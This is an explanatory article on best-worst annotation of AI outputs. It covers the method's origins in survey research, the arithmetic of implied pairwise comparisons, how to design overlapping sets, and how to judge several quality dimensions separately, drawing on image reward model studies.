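# Best-worst annotation: comparing many AI outputs by marking the strongest and weakest on each dimension

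## What annotators are asked to do, and where the method came from

In best-worst annotation, an annotator looks at several AI outputs (texts, images or videos) side by side and marks only the strongest and the weakest on one defined quality, such as accuracy. If several qualities matter, the annotator repeats this with the same outputs for each one. Researchers use the marks to compare systems, and developers use them as training data. The method comes from best-worst scaling, a survey technique that the choice researcher Jordan Louviere devised in 1987.

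Suppose an image model has produced six pictures for the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door, with the word OPEN above it". The annotator sees all six at once and first judges how faithful they are to the prompt. One picture has everything in place, and another has a red door and a sign that reads OPNE. The annotator marks the first as best and the second as worst, and leaves the other four unmarked. The annotator then judges all six again on visual quality. This time the picture that followed the prompt exactly may be the worst, because its front wheel looks melted. The six pictures form a set, faithfulness and visual quality are two dimensions, and picking the best and worst outputs on one dimension is a best-worst choice.

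Researchers used almost exactly this task to collect data for *HPSv3++* (2026), an image reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict how good an output is. They generated six images for each of about 185,000 prompts with a single model, Qwen-Image, and asked annotators to pick the best and worst of the six, once for fidelity to the prompt and once for aesthetic quality. For fidelity, annotators had to check details such as the number of objects, left and right positions, the direction of a person's gaze and, where the prompt called for lettering, the punctuation. For aesthetics, they had to treat a malformed body as a more serious flaw than a faint artificial sheen, and they could not choose an image as the best if its structure had plainly collapsed.

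When annotators could not tell the six images apart on a dimension, the researchers discarded the set for that dimension. They also excluded prompts that contradicted themselves or made no sense. About 145,000 choices remained for fidelity and 164,000 for aesthetics. If every prompt was sent out for annotation, more than a fifth of the sets yielded no choice on fidelity and more than a tenth yielded none on aesthetics. A capable model presumably gets all six images right for many simple prompts, which leaves annotators no worst image to mark.

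The marks are also purely relative, so if all six bicycles are bad, one of them is still marked best. Louviere, Flynn and Marley (2015) warn in the opening chapter of *Best-Worst Scaling*, their guide to the method, that the best option in a set need not be acceptable. Some annotation teams therefore let annotators reject the whole set. For the training data in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators either picked the best and worst of several images for a prompt or indicated that all were unsatisfactory.

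### Grades, pairs and rankings

Another way to judge the same six pictures is absolute scoring, in which the annotator grades each picture by itself. For the image model in *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators also had six images per prompt, but they graded each one from 1 to 5. The developers then treated grades of 4 and 5 as good and 1 and 2 as bad, and discarded the 3s.

Annotators can disagree about where one grade ends and the next begins. In *InfluMatch* (2026), a system that searches for social-media influencers to fit a brief, annotators graded candidates 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, without a rubric for the boundaries. The same labelling tool also had a best-worst task, in which they saw three candidates and picked the best and the worst with five criteria in view. Two annotators who disagree about what earns a 2 can still pick the same best and worst candidates.

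Pairwise comparison also avoids grades. The annotator sees two pictures and chooses the better one. K outputs form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so six pictures make 15. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video models, the annotation tool generated all 15 pairs of the six models' videos for each prompt, 750 pairs in total. The voting buttons stayed locked for ten seconds so that annotators would watch the clips, and a break screen appeared after every 50 pairs. By marking only the best and worst of six clips, an annotator settles nine of the 15 pairs but has to keep six clips in mind instead of two.

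A full ranking requires the most from the annotator, who must put every output in order, including the four middling pictures in the bicycle example. Researchers often allow ties. Annotators for *EditScore* (2025), a reward model for image editing, ranked five edited images on three dimensions and could group images of similar quality. An answer of 3|12|45 puts image 3 first, images 1 and 2 tied behind it, and images 4 and 5 tied for last. For *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two language researchers ranked sets of four AI-generated research ideas in much the same way, separately on five criteria.

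Papers do not always use different names for these formats. *HPSv3++* says in its main text that annotators make "pairwise comparisons", and explains only in the appendix that they looked at six images and picked two.

### The score behind the choices

What the marks are supposed to measure is a latent score: the position of each picture on a dimension, which nobody can observe directly. The usual account of how choices reveal it goes back to the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who in 1927 had people choose the better of two objects and worked out what the choices implied. Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013), in *An Introduction to the Application of (Case 1) Best-Worst Scaling in Marketing*, write the idea as

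S = V + ε

for each object. V is the stable part, the latent score itself. The error ε is random and changes from one judgement to the next, because an annotator overlooks the misspelt sign, say, or is tired. S is the value that counts at the moment of choosing, and the annotator picks as best the picture whose S is then highest. Daniel McFadden extended the theory in 1974 from pairs to sets of three or more.

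The theory needs annotators' errors to estimate how far apart two outputs are. Suppose annotators compare two of the bicycle pictures a hundred times. The pictures are far apart on the dimension if the first wins 95 times, and close if it wins 55 times. If annotators never made errors, the first picture would win all hundred times in either case, and the choices would give the order of the pictures but no distances. Economists tend to interpret ε as the researcher's ignorance of what drives a choice, while psychologists attribute it to variability in the person choosing. *Introduction and overview of the book* notes that the two interpretations can lead to the same mathematics.

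They add a caution that matters more for annotating AI outputs. Their models describe a single person, and pooling choices from many people requires further assumptions that need testing. Pooling seems fairly harmless for judging faithfulness to a prompt, since people who disagree about whether the door is blue are mostly making mistakes. But when annotators judge visual quality, a picture that half of them love and the other half dislike can get the same middling score as one that leaves everybody indifferent.

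### Overlapping sets, or one look at everything

Researchers put best-worst choices to work in two rather different designs, and much of what holds for one fails for the other.

Researchers use overlapping sets to score every output in a large pool. No annotator could compare thousands of outputs at once, so each annotator sees small sets, and each output appears in several sets alongside different outputs. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Capturing Reliable Fine-Grained Sentiment Associations by Crowdsourcing and Best–Worst Scaling*, used this method for words and short phrases, asking annotators which of four terms was the most positive and which was the most negative. For n terms, they drew 2n sets of four, so each term appeared in about eight sets. They also required all terms to appear about equally often and every pair of terms to appear together about equally often.

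Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017), in *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, applied a stricter version to tweets. No two tweets appeared together in more than one set, so each was compared with 24 others across its eight sets. A tweet compared only with furious ones would look calm. Ideally the other tweets would range from weak to strong, but nobody knows their strength before the annotation, so the researchers choose them at random. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) used the same method on historical survey texts, with 2,000 sets of four and each text in exactly eight sets. Both language models and people made the choices.

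With a small pool, the sets can be balanced exactly. In their tutorial, Louviere and colleagues used ten sets of three to measure how likely Sydney residents were to visit six weekend destinations. Each destination appeared five times in total and appeared with each of the others twice, an arrangement called a balanced incomplete block design. Showing every object equally often also keeps respondents from guessing that the survey is really about one of them. The same design would work for the six bicycle pictures, where ten questions per dimension would give every picture a score, including the middling ones.

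The single-set design asks one question per dimension. The annotator sees all the outputs for a prompt once, and the researchers keep only the best and worst. *HPSv3++* and the Qwen-Image training data use this design. *Seedance 1.0* (2025), which describes a video model, also used best and worst picks, but required that the best video on one dimension not be inferior to the worst on the others. The single-set design is much cheaper, but it leaves a good deal unknown. On each dimension, four of the six bicycles get no label. The choices also don't connect different prompts, since the best bicycle is never compared with the best picture of a mountain lake. The result is separate contrasts with no common scale, which is enough for giving a model pairs of better and worse examples to learn from.

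Some studies fall in between. In *Tree-of-Text* (2026), a project on writing sports reports from tables of statistics, annotators saw five summaries of each match together, as in the single-set design. One was a reference text and the other four came from different prompting methods. Annotators picked the best and worst for coherence, conciseness and grammaticality. Because every match had summaries from the same five sources, the researchers could add up the picks to score each source, though not each individual summary.

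A looser variant lets annotators mark several outputs as best and several as worst. In one experiment in *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021), two annotators viewed 1,296 images in grids of nine and noted any that were significantly better or worse than the rest. They could also leave a grid unmarked. This variant suits a case where two of the bicycles are equally good and three have botched signs, because annotators don't have to invent a difference. But each annotator must decide what counts as "significantly" better, which is the same boundary problem that absolute scores have. Agreement between the two was slight, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers attributed to the subjectivity of the task.

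### From consumer surveys to language data

In 1987, at the University of Alberta, Louviere began to wonder what he could do with people's bottom choice as well as their top one. According to *Introduction and overview of the book*, he made up a small task and gave it to a doctoral student, Tulin Erdem, who completed it and asked how it worked. Louviere replied that he had "no idea", and he spent the next several years finding out. The first paper, with Adam Finn, appeared in 1992 and found that the public was not very worried about food safety compared with other issues. Marketing journals rejected the papers that followed, and the method made little progress for most of the decade.

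Best-worst scaling built on older ideas. Thurstone's paired comparisons supplied the theory of noisy choice, and as Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez point out, best-worst scaling with only two items per set is paired comparison. In 1968 Anthony Marley, a mathematical psychologist, proposed a model with judgements of both the superior and the inferior alternative. He did not at first see a use for it in surveys, but he later joined Louviere and worked out the formal theory, which they published in 2005. Market researchers had by then taken up the method to avoid rating scales, which different people use in different ways, and to avoid large numbers of paired comparisons. For a study of 72 academic journals in the tutorial by Louviere and colleagues, comparing every pair would have required 2,556 comparisons.

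Language researchers began using the method in the 2010s. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez list datasets from 2012 onwards that used it to grade relations between words, word senses, and the sentiment of words and phrases. In 2017 they extended it to whole tweets, having people judge 7,097 of them for anger, fear, joy or sadness. Using it to judge whole texts written by machines is a small further step.

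Many of these researchers, and the market research industry in the United States, also call the method MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. Louviere and his co-authors object to the name. They find it "curious" that the inventor apparently may not name his own invention. They also object because the name describes only one way of reaching an answer, in which a person considers every possible pairing of a best with a worst and chooses the pair that lies furthest apart. There are 12 such pairings for four items, and there would be 30 for six bicycle pictures. An annotator may instead find the best picture first and then look for the worst among the remaining five, or do the reverse. Louviere and his co-authors consider the difference largely irrelevant to inferences about large numbers of people.

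The book divides best-worst scaling into three cases, and only case 1, in which people choose among whole items, applies to AI outputs here. In case 2, the annotator would see a single picture of a bicycle and pick its best and worst features, perhaps the colours and the lettering. In case 3, people also choose among whole items, but the researcher builds each item from a list of attributes, such as the price and flying time of an airline ticket, to learn how much people value each attribute. Judging six pictures on faithfulness and then on visual quality is case 1 done twice, because the annotator chooses among pictures both times, even though the task involves several qualities, as case 2 does.

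The Best Worst Method, which Jafar Rezaei proposed in 2015, has a confusingly similar name, but it weights the criteria in a decision. The person deciding picks the most and least important criteria, then rates on a numerical scale how much more important the first is than each of the others, and how much more important each of the others is than the last. Solving an optimisation problem based on these ratings gives the weights. For the bicycle pictures, the method could help to settle how much faithfulness should count relative to visual quality, but it would not compare the pictures.

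In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N outputs for a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Unlike best-worst annotation, this needs no annotator at that point and doesn't use the worst output. The two ideas appear together in *ImageReward* (2023), an early reward model for images. Annotators picked the best and worst of eight images for each of 371 prompts. The researchers then had several automatic scorers rank the same eight, and measured how often each scorer, when selecting one, two or four images, picked the annotators' best image and how often it filtered out their worst.

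## What a best and a worst choice reveal, and how many outputs to show

When an annotator marks one of the six bicycle pictures as the most faithful to the prompt, that picture beats the other five. The picture marked as worst loses to the other five. This makes ten comparisons, but both groups of five include the comparison between the best picture and the worst, so only nine are different. These nine are implied pairs: the annotator settles them without anyone asking about them one by one. For a set of K outputs, the number of implied pairs is

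2(K − 1) − 1 = 2K − 3

out of K(K − 1)/2 pairs in total. The four unmarked pictures form six more pairs among themselves, and the choice leaves all six open.

Some papers count the pair of best and worst twice. Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Taboo language across the globe*, had people in 17 countries judge swear words and ordinary words in sets of six. They count 2(N − 1) comparisons per choice, which would be ten for their sets. *CHEER-Ekman* (2025), in which a language model judged the emotions in sentences, equates one choice among four with six pairwise comparisons, but the correct number is five. Four sentences have only six pairs, so six comparisons would rank them completely.

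| Outputs in the set | Pairs in total | Implied pairs | Share settled | Bits in a best-worst choice | Bits in a full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 60% | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 28 | 13 | 46% | 5.8 | 15.3 |
| 20 | 190 | 37 | 19% | 8.6 | 61.1 |

*Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, points out that choosing the best and worst of three outputs ranks all three. Each further output adds a pair with every output already shown, but the choice reveals the order of only two more pairs. The twentieth output, for example, adds 19 pairs, and 17 of them add to the number left unordered.

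Of the nine pairs implied by picking the best and worst of six pictures, four depend only on the best pick, four depend only on the worst pick, and one is supported by both. The difference matters if annotators are surer about one end than the other. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling*, one of the human annotators and the language model GPT-4 agreed at 0.47 on the best text and 0.68 on the worst, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suspect that their texts caused the gap. Some developers keep only the pair that both picks support. For *OneReward* (2025), an image-editing project, annotators picked the best and worst of several candidates on each dimension, and the two picks became one winner-loser pair.

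### The unmarked middle

The four unmarked pictures have the same label, but they may not be equally good, because nobody has compared them with each other. One may have nothing wrong except a slightly crooked letter, while another may have a green bicycle and no sign at all. In *EditScore*, by contrast, annotators who gave two images the same rank had compared them and found them similar.

Marking the best and worst outputs shows that each unmarked output lies somewhere between them. *Valence without meaning*, a study in which people picked the most positive and most negative of six invented words such as "floal" and "divords", makes this point about the words that nobody picked. The choice doesn't show how wide the range between best and worst is.

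When Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured how often people agreed that one term was more positive than another, they correctly counted a choice as evidence about two terms only if the annotator had picked at least one of them as most positive or most negative. In the same analysis, more than 90% of the implied pairs ordered the two terms correctly when the terms were at least 0.4 apart on a scale from −1 to 1. The implied pairs contradicted one another more often when the terms were closer together.

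### How much information one answer contains

The two clicks settle nine pairs, but picking the best picture settles five of them at once, so the pairs are not nine separate pieces of information. A fairer measure is the number of different answers the annotator could have given. If all M possible answers are equally likely, one answer contains log₂ M bits, so the answer to a yes-or-no question contains one bit.

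As in the MaxDiff account, there are K(K − 1) ways to mark one of K outputs as best and another as worst. For four outputs, the 12 possible answers amount to about 3.6 bits, against 4.6 bits for a full ranking with its 24 possible orders. For six outputs, the 30 possible answers amount to 4.9 bits, against 9.5 bits for 720 orders. A choice among six settles 60% of the pairs but supplies only about half of the information in a full ranking. The other 4.6 bits are in the order of the four unmarked outputs, which can be arranged in 24 ways.

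We can also measure the difference by counting the pairwise questions that each choice replaces. An annotator could find the best and worst of six pictures with seven well-chosen comparisons. Three comparisons split the pictures into three winners and three losers, two more find the best of the winners, and the last two find the worst of the losers. For four pictures, four comparisons are enough. So a choice among six replaces seven questions rather than nine.

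These figures are upper limits because they assume that every answer is equally likely and that the annotator makes no mistakes. If one bicycle has obviously melted, almost anyone could predict the pick for worst, so that pick gives a developer little new information.

### Marking several at each end

With twenty outputs, marking only one at each end leaves 153 of the 190 pairs open. The annotator could instead mark the three best and the three worst, without ordering the outputs within either group. The three best then beat the 14 in the middle, which gives 42 pairs, and they beat the three worst, which gives nine more. The middle 14 beat the three worst, for another 42. Together this settles 93 pairs, about half of the total and two and a half times as many as a single best and worst. In general, marking t outputs at the top and b at the bottom settles

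t(K − t) + b(K − t − b)

pairs. The information in the answer rises from 8.6 to about 19.6 bits. If the annotator also ordered the three outputs within each group, only six more pairs would follow.

Smaller sets benefit too. Marking the two best and two worst of the six bicycles settles 12 of the 15 pairs instead of nine.

The extra pairs are less dependable, though. An annotator who marks the best three outputs has to separate the third-best from the fourth-best, and those two may be nearly the same. The single best and worst outputs usually stand out more. Also, if only one of twenty videos is bad, an annotator who has to mark the three worst will include two acceptable ones. Letting annotators mark as many as they like avoids this, but brings back the boundary problem of absolute scores.

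### Filling the gaps with overlapping sets

Researchers who need the order of the middle outputs can show them again in different sets. Suppose an annotator sees pictures A, B, C and D and leaves B and C unmarked. If B and C appear together in a later set and the annotator picks B as the best, B ranks above C. A third picture can also connect them. If B beats X in one set and X beats C in another, then B should beat C even if nobody ever sees the two together. This only works when X ranks between them. If X beats both B and C, their order is still unknown.

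For example, adding a seventh bicycle picture gives us pictures A to G, which form 21 pairs. Seven sets of three pictures can include every pair exactly once. We assume that the true order is alphabetical, with A the most faithful to the prompt, and that the annotator makes no mistakes.

| Set | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | A | D |
| B, C, E | B | E |
| C, D, F | C | F |
| D, E, G | D | G |
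| A, E, F | A | F |
| B, F, G | B | G |
| A, C, G | A | G |

Each set of three yields a full ranking, so the seven answers settle all 21 pairs. A wins all six of its comparisons, B wins five, and so on down to G, which wins none. D is best once, worst once and unmarked once, which puts it in the middle. A single question with all seven pictures would have settled 11 pairs and left B to F unordered. The annotator has to look at 21 pictures rather than seven, but asking about every pair separately would have meant looking at 42.

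The design has no protection against mistakes, because the annotator compares each pair only once. If the annotator wrongly prefers C to B in the second set, the final order starts A, C, B, with no sign of a mistake. A wrong preference for C over A in the last set is detectable, because it creates a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But the researchers can't tell from the seven answers which of the three comparisons is wrong. They would need more sets or more annotators to find out.

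*Perceived Situational Appropriateness as a Predictor of Consumers' Food and Beverage Choices* used an even smaller design with more repetition. Participants saw bananas, lychees, oranges and passionfruit in all four possible sets of three, so each fruit appeared three times and each pair appeared together twice.

### Rules for building the sets

As in the studies of sentiment and tweets, every output should appear about equally often, or some scores will depend on far fewer judgements than others. The same two outputs should appear together as rarely as possible, since comparing them again usually reveals less than comparing one of them with a new output. The sets must also connect the whole pool. If annotators compare pictures 1 to 50 only with each other, and pictures 51 to 100 only with each other, they can rank the pictures within each half but cannot tell which half is better.

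Kiritchenko and Mohammad also required that no set contain the same term twice and that no two sets be identical. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017), which measured how strongly words express emotions, allowed two sets to share at most two words. In *Scoring best-worst data in unbalanced many-item designs*, Hollis (2018) used simulations and experiments to show that the make-up of the sets can affect the quality of the scores.

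Perfect balance is possible only for certain combinations of item count, set count and set size. *Does the relative importance of the OxCAP-MH's capability items differ*, a study of what people value in life, showed each participant 16 items in 16 sets of six. This allows every item to appear six times and every pair to appear together exactly twice. *Can language enhance physical therapists' willingness to follow Choosing Wisely recommendations?* arranged 60 recommendations in 105 sets of four, which allows each to appear seven times. The researchers call this a balanced incomplete block design, but the pairs cannot be balanced. Sixty recommendations form 1,770 pairs, and 105 sets of four can include at most 630 of them, so most pairs never appeared together.

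For large pools, researchers usually draw the sets at random within the rules. Kiritchenko and Mohammad recommend about 1.5 to 2 sets per item. With four items per set, each item then appears six to eight times. With six, it would appear nine to twelve times, so the recommendation makes sense only for a given set size. At the upper end, a pool of 1,000 outputs needs 2,000 sets of four, which yield at most 10,000 implied pairs out of 499,500, or about 2%. For the rest, the scores depend on chains of comparisons, which the statistical models in a later section use more systematically.

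The rule is flexible. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tried 1, 1.5 and 2 sets per term on 3,207 terms (words and short phrases). The results were about equally reliable as long as the total number of judgements was the same, so researchers could have five people judge two sets per term or ten people judge one. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* also used one set per item, with 50 sets for 50 faces. Comparing every pair would have taken 1,225 questions.

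The number of people judging each set can also be small. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had ten people judge each set of terms for sentiment, then recomputed the scores from fewer judgements. The ranking from one randomly chosen judgement per set correlated at 0.96 with the ranking from all ten, and the ranking from three correlated at 0.99. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples came from the same ten judgements. But each term appeared in eight sets, so even one judgement per set gave it eight chances to be picked.

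When a language model annotates, adding sets is the natural way to get more judgements. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge each set only once and increased the number of sets per text to 3, 6 and 12. In *CHEER-Ekman*, though, accuracy levelled off as the researchers added more sets.

Long lists create another problem in surveys, where researchers often want separate scores for each person. *Best-Worst Scaling with many items* (Chrzan and Peitz, 2019) compared two solutions. An "express" design shows each person only some of the items, several times each, while a "sparse" design shows each person all the items, but each one only rarely. The sparse design recovered known scores better. For AI outputs, this is a mild argument for spreading each annotator's work across the pool, though most projects combine the annotators' choices anyway.

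All these designs fix the sets in advance. *K-Sort Arena* (2024), a platform that compares more than two image or video models at a time, chooses each new comparison based on earlier votes. It balances testing models whose ability is still uncertain against choosing match-ups that are likely to be useful. In simulations, this helped the ranking stabilize sooner.

### How many outputs to show at once

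Language researchers usually show four items per set. Market researchers typically show four or five, according to *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?*, and give each person eight to fifteen sets. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* used sets of five short descriptions of life values, such as "Helpful, honest, forgiving".

Counting bits gives some support for these habits. If most of the effort goes into looking at outputs, the useful figure is the number of bits per output seen. A choice among three outputs contains 0.86 bits per output, compared with 0.90 for four, 0.82 for six and 0.43 for twenty. Four is highest by a small margin, and the calculation ignores mistakes. Showing three to six outputs looks reasonable on this measure, while showing twenty looks wasteful.

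Sulpizio and colleagues used sets of six words, citing Hollis (2019), *The role of number of items per trial in best–worst scaling experiments*, for six items per trial as the best choice for data quality and efficiency. Each word appeared in 30 different sets. A session of about 45 sets took at most 15 minutes, so participants spent at most about 20 seconds per set, on average, reading six words and picking two.

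This probably does not carry over to long outputs. Nobody can watch six ten-second videos in 20 seconds. Six answers of 500 words each take more than ten minutes to read, and by the sixth the annotator may have forgotten what was wrong with the first. Having to reread adds to the time each extra output takes. Pictures are closer to words because all six can be in view at once, but checking six pictures for the number of fingers or the spelling of a sign is still slower than reading six words.

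Even with short items, sets of six don't guarantee reliable scores. Researchers often check reliability by randomly dividing the annotations into two halves, computing scores from each half and correlating them. In Sulpizio and colleagues' study, this split-half reliability exceeded 0.80 in most countries when people judged how offensive or pleasant words were, but it was generally lower when they judged how exciting or concrete the words were. In *Valence without meaning*, where people judged invented words six at a time, it was only 0.59. It was 0.55 in a second experiment, where people also had to write definitions for the words they picked. All these cases used the same number of items, so much of the difference in reliability must have come from how difficult the question was.

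Sets of four have worked for longer material. In *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021) had people judge which pair of sentences in each set was closest in meaning and which was least close. Each item was a pair, so a set contained eight sentences. They used 5,500 items in 11,000 sets, with two people judging each set, and the split-half reliability was a respectable 0.84. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad reached 0.95 for words and phrases with only 50% more judgements in each half. These results suggest that longer or subtler items need more judgements, but they don't isolate the effect of set size.

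For long texts and videos, three or four outputs per set is therefore a safer starting point than six. A developer could test this in a pilot by giving annotators the same total time for sets of three, four and six, then comparing how reliable the scores are. Using the same number of sets of each size instead would favour the larger sets, because annotators would see more outputs and spend more time on them.

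### Sorting a large pool in passes

When sets are drawn at random, many questions compare outputs that are far apart, so the answer is easy to guess. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) devised iterated best-worst scaling, which instead sorts a large pool into ever finer groups. They modelled it on Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm that compares every item in a list with a reference item.

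The first question shows four outputs drawn at random. The annotator picks the best and the worst, which then serve as reference points, and the other two go into a middle group. Every further question shows the two reference outputs together with two new ones, and the annotator again picks the best and worst of the four. There are four possible results:

- The reference outputs are still best and worst. Both newcomers lie between them and go into the middle group.
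- One newcomer is best and the other is worst. The first goes into an upper group and the second into a lower group.
- One newcomer is best, but the old worst remains the worst. The winner goes into the upper group. The other newcomer belongs in the upper group if it beats the old best, and in the middle group otherwise.
- One newcomer is worst, but the old best remains the best. This works the same way at the lower end.

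The last two cases require one more judgement, because a best-worst choice among four outputs doesn't show which of the two unmarked outputs is better. If a newcomer beats the old best, the old best and the second newcomer both go unmarked, and the algorithm can't place the second newcomer without comparing them.

After one pass, every output is in the upper, middle or lower group. The annotators then repeat the procedure inside each group, which gives nine groups after two passes, 27 after three and 81 after four. The groups are ordered, so their numbers work as a fine-grained scale.

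The groups are not equally large, however. On average, about 60% of the pool falls between the best and worst of four random outputs, so after three passes the group in the exact middle would contain more than a fifth of the pool. The method therefore separates good outputs from very good ones better than it separates mediocre ones from each other. It also can't correct some mistakes. An output that an annotator wrongly puts in the lower group in the first pass stays there, because later passes compare it only with other outputs in that group.

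Each pass takes about half as many questions as there are outputs, since every question places two. Excluding the extra judgements, three passes take about 1.5 questions per output, which is no more than the usual rule for random sets. But Han and colleagues compare the workload with that of direct rating, where an annotator scores each output once. Each best-worst pass goes through the whole pool again, and a best-worst question takes longer than a rating. They cite an earlier finding that best-worst scaling took about 4.5 times as long as assigning categories.

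A test of the method on Amazon product reviews collected 4,000 annotations over three passes, with one worker per question. The average star rating rose steadily, though not perfectly, from the lowest group of reviews to the highest. Annotators did better with two columns of buttons than with an interface where they dragged four reviews up and down a bar to show the distances between them.

Han and colleagues then looked for a cheaper method that would produce nearly the same order. Ten workers rated each of 100 reviews in each of six formats, including a seven-point scale, a slider and a blank line on which they clicked. With only one rating per review, the sliders came closest to the order from iterated best-worst scaling. With more ratings, all the formats came closer. The average slider rating correlated at 0.881 with the original star ratings, the same as the seven-point scale. The researchers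 also trained a model on 4,000 slider annotations, and its ranking of reviews correlated at 0.73 with the iterated order.

Han and colleagues conclude that researchers can comfortably use direct ratings for large collections. That seems right for product reviews, since the text usually makes clear whether the customer liked the product. The case is weaker for AI outputs. When workers in the same study used the slider to rate chatbot replies, their ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.3. The study did not sort those replies with iterated best-worst scaling, so it is unknown whether direct comparisons would have worked better on the kind of material where annotators disagree most.

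## Judging several dimensions separately

Suppose an annotator must pick the best bicycle picture overall. One picture spells the sign correctly but has a melted wheel, and another has perfect wheels but no sign. The annotator must decide how much the sign matters compared with the wheels, and the answer doesn't record that decision. If two annotators pick different pictures, the developer can't tell whether one of them missed a fault or they weighed the same faults differently.

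In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how different errors affect overall grades. One group of crowdworkers graded language models' answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a second group checked the same answers for ten types of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall grade most, while factual errors and misstating information from the request lowered it much less. The researchers suspect that annotators take shortcuts, since a refusal is obvious but checking a fact takes work. Training on such grades therefore rewards factual accuracy only weakly.

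An overall verdict can also hide a weakness in the better system. In the tests for *OneReward*, 40 people judged how well five systems filled in a missing part of an image. The project's own model produced usable images 69% of the time, against 52% for the runner-up, but ranked third for consistency of style. For *EditReward* (2025), a reward model for image editing, annotators graded images separately for following the instruction and for visual quality. Their judgements varied more on one dimension than on the other, which a single grade would have hidden.

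### Best on one dimension, worst on another

Let's call the six bicycle pictures A to F and suppose that we know their latent scores, here out of ten.

| Picture | What it looks like | Faithfulness | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything in place, but a melted wheel | 9 | 2 |
| B | One crooked letter, ordinary lighting | 7 | 6 |
| C | Bicycle stands next to the door, blurred | 6 | 4 |
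| D | No sign, beautiful lighting | 4 | 9 |
| E | Green bicycle, flat colours | 3 | 5 |
| F | Red door, sign reads OPNE, sharp | 1 | 7 |

On faithfulness, A is best and F is worst. On visual quality, D is best and A is worst. An annotator giving one overall verdict would have to call A good or bad, but separate choices record both its strength and its weakness. If the two dimensions are unrelated, the best of six pictures on one dimension has a one-in-six chance of being the worst on the other.

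In one case from *OneReward*, annotators compared four portraits of a freckled child with red hair. The fourth matched the prompt best but was the worst for consistency, which covers how smoothly colour, texture and lighting blend. The researchers kept both labels.

Judging each dimension separately can still miss a good compromise. Picture B is second on faithfulness and third on visual quality, and many people would choose it for a poster. But it is neither best nor worst on either dimension, so it gets no label.

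### What a dimension needs

Annotators need a definition that covers what to ignore as well as what to judge. In *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, Mohammad (2025) had people rate words for arousal (how active or excited something is) and dominance (how powerful or in control it is). People might easily have rated pleasantness instead, so the instructions stated that the task was "not about sentiment" and gave counterexamples: a flower is positive but inactive, a murderer is negative but active, and a tyrant is negative but strong. An instruction on visual quality for AI images could similarly include a beautiful picture of the wrong object. The annotation guide for *VisionReward* (2024), a reward model for images and videos, gave more than ten examples for each judgement.

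The definitions of two dimensions can overlap unnoticed. In *HPSv3++*, faithfulness to the prompt includes the lettering, and the list of aesthetic faults includes unreadable text. A garbled sign can therefore make the same picture worst on both dimensions, even if the annotator judges them separately.

Annotators also need a rule for which faults matter most, because two people can spot the same faults in six pictures and still disagree about which picture is worst. *HPSv3++* settles many such cases for aesthetics with the rule that a malformed body outweighs a faint artificial sheen. For faithfulness, the published instructions list what to check but don't rank the faults, so an annotator has to decide whether a picture with two bicycles is worse than one with a misspelt sign.

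Finally, annotators need a way to report that they see no difference. Without it, they have to pick at random, and random picks look the same as real preferences in the data. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which collected comparisons across several kinds of output, let annotators mark two responses as equivalent on each dimension. In *OneReward*, annotators dropped a dimension for a set if the differences were negligible.

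The number of usable labels varies by dimension. The rankings of edited images in *EditScore* yielded 944 usable pairs for following the prompt, 890 for consistency and 1,238 for overall quality. Annotators probably tied fewer images on overall quality because images that are equal on one dimension often differ on another.

### The halo effect

Even with good definitions, annotators may let a general impression influence every answer. If picture A looks ugly, an annotator may judge its sign more harshly. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) notes that a later definition counts any correlation between two attributes that are actually independent as a halo effect. For AI outputs, it's hard to know whether the attributes are independent. A capable model may produce pictures that are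 both faithful and attractive, and the scores would then correlate even if every annotator judged perfectly.

Hosking and colleagues avoided this problem by including answers to the wrong question. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, but one was written for a different request. That answer was off topic, but there was no reason to expect it to contain more false statements. Annotators still marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although they were told to judge factuality regardless of the request. They did not mark it down for repetition or formatting, so the spillover affected only some dimensions.

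In a second experiment, the researchers prompted models to sound cautious or confident, and checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. Both experiments used yes-or-no questions about each answer. Best-worst choices probably don't remove this kind of error, because a confident tone can also help an answer win a comparison.

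Language models that act as judges show similar effects. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies. The raw grades for different competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but this could partly reflect real ability, since good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each grade from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency, then measured halo as the correlation between what remained of the grades after subtracting the predictions.

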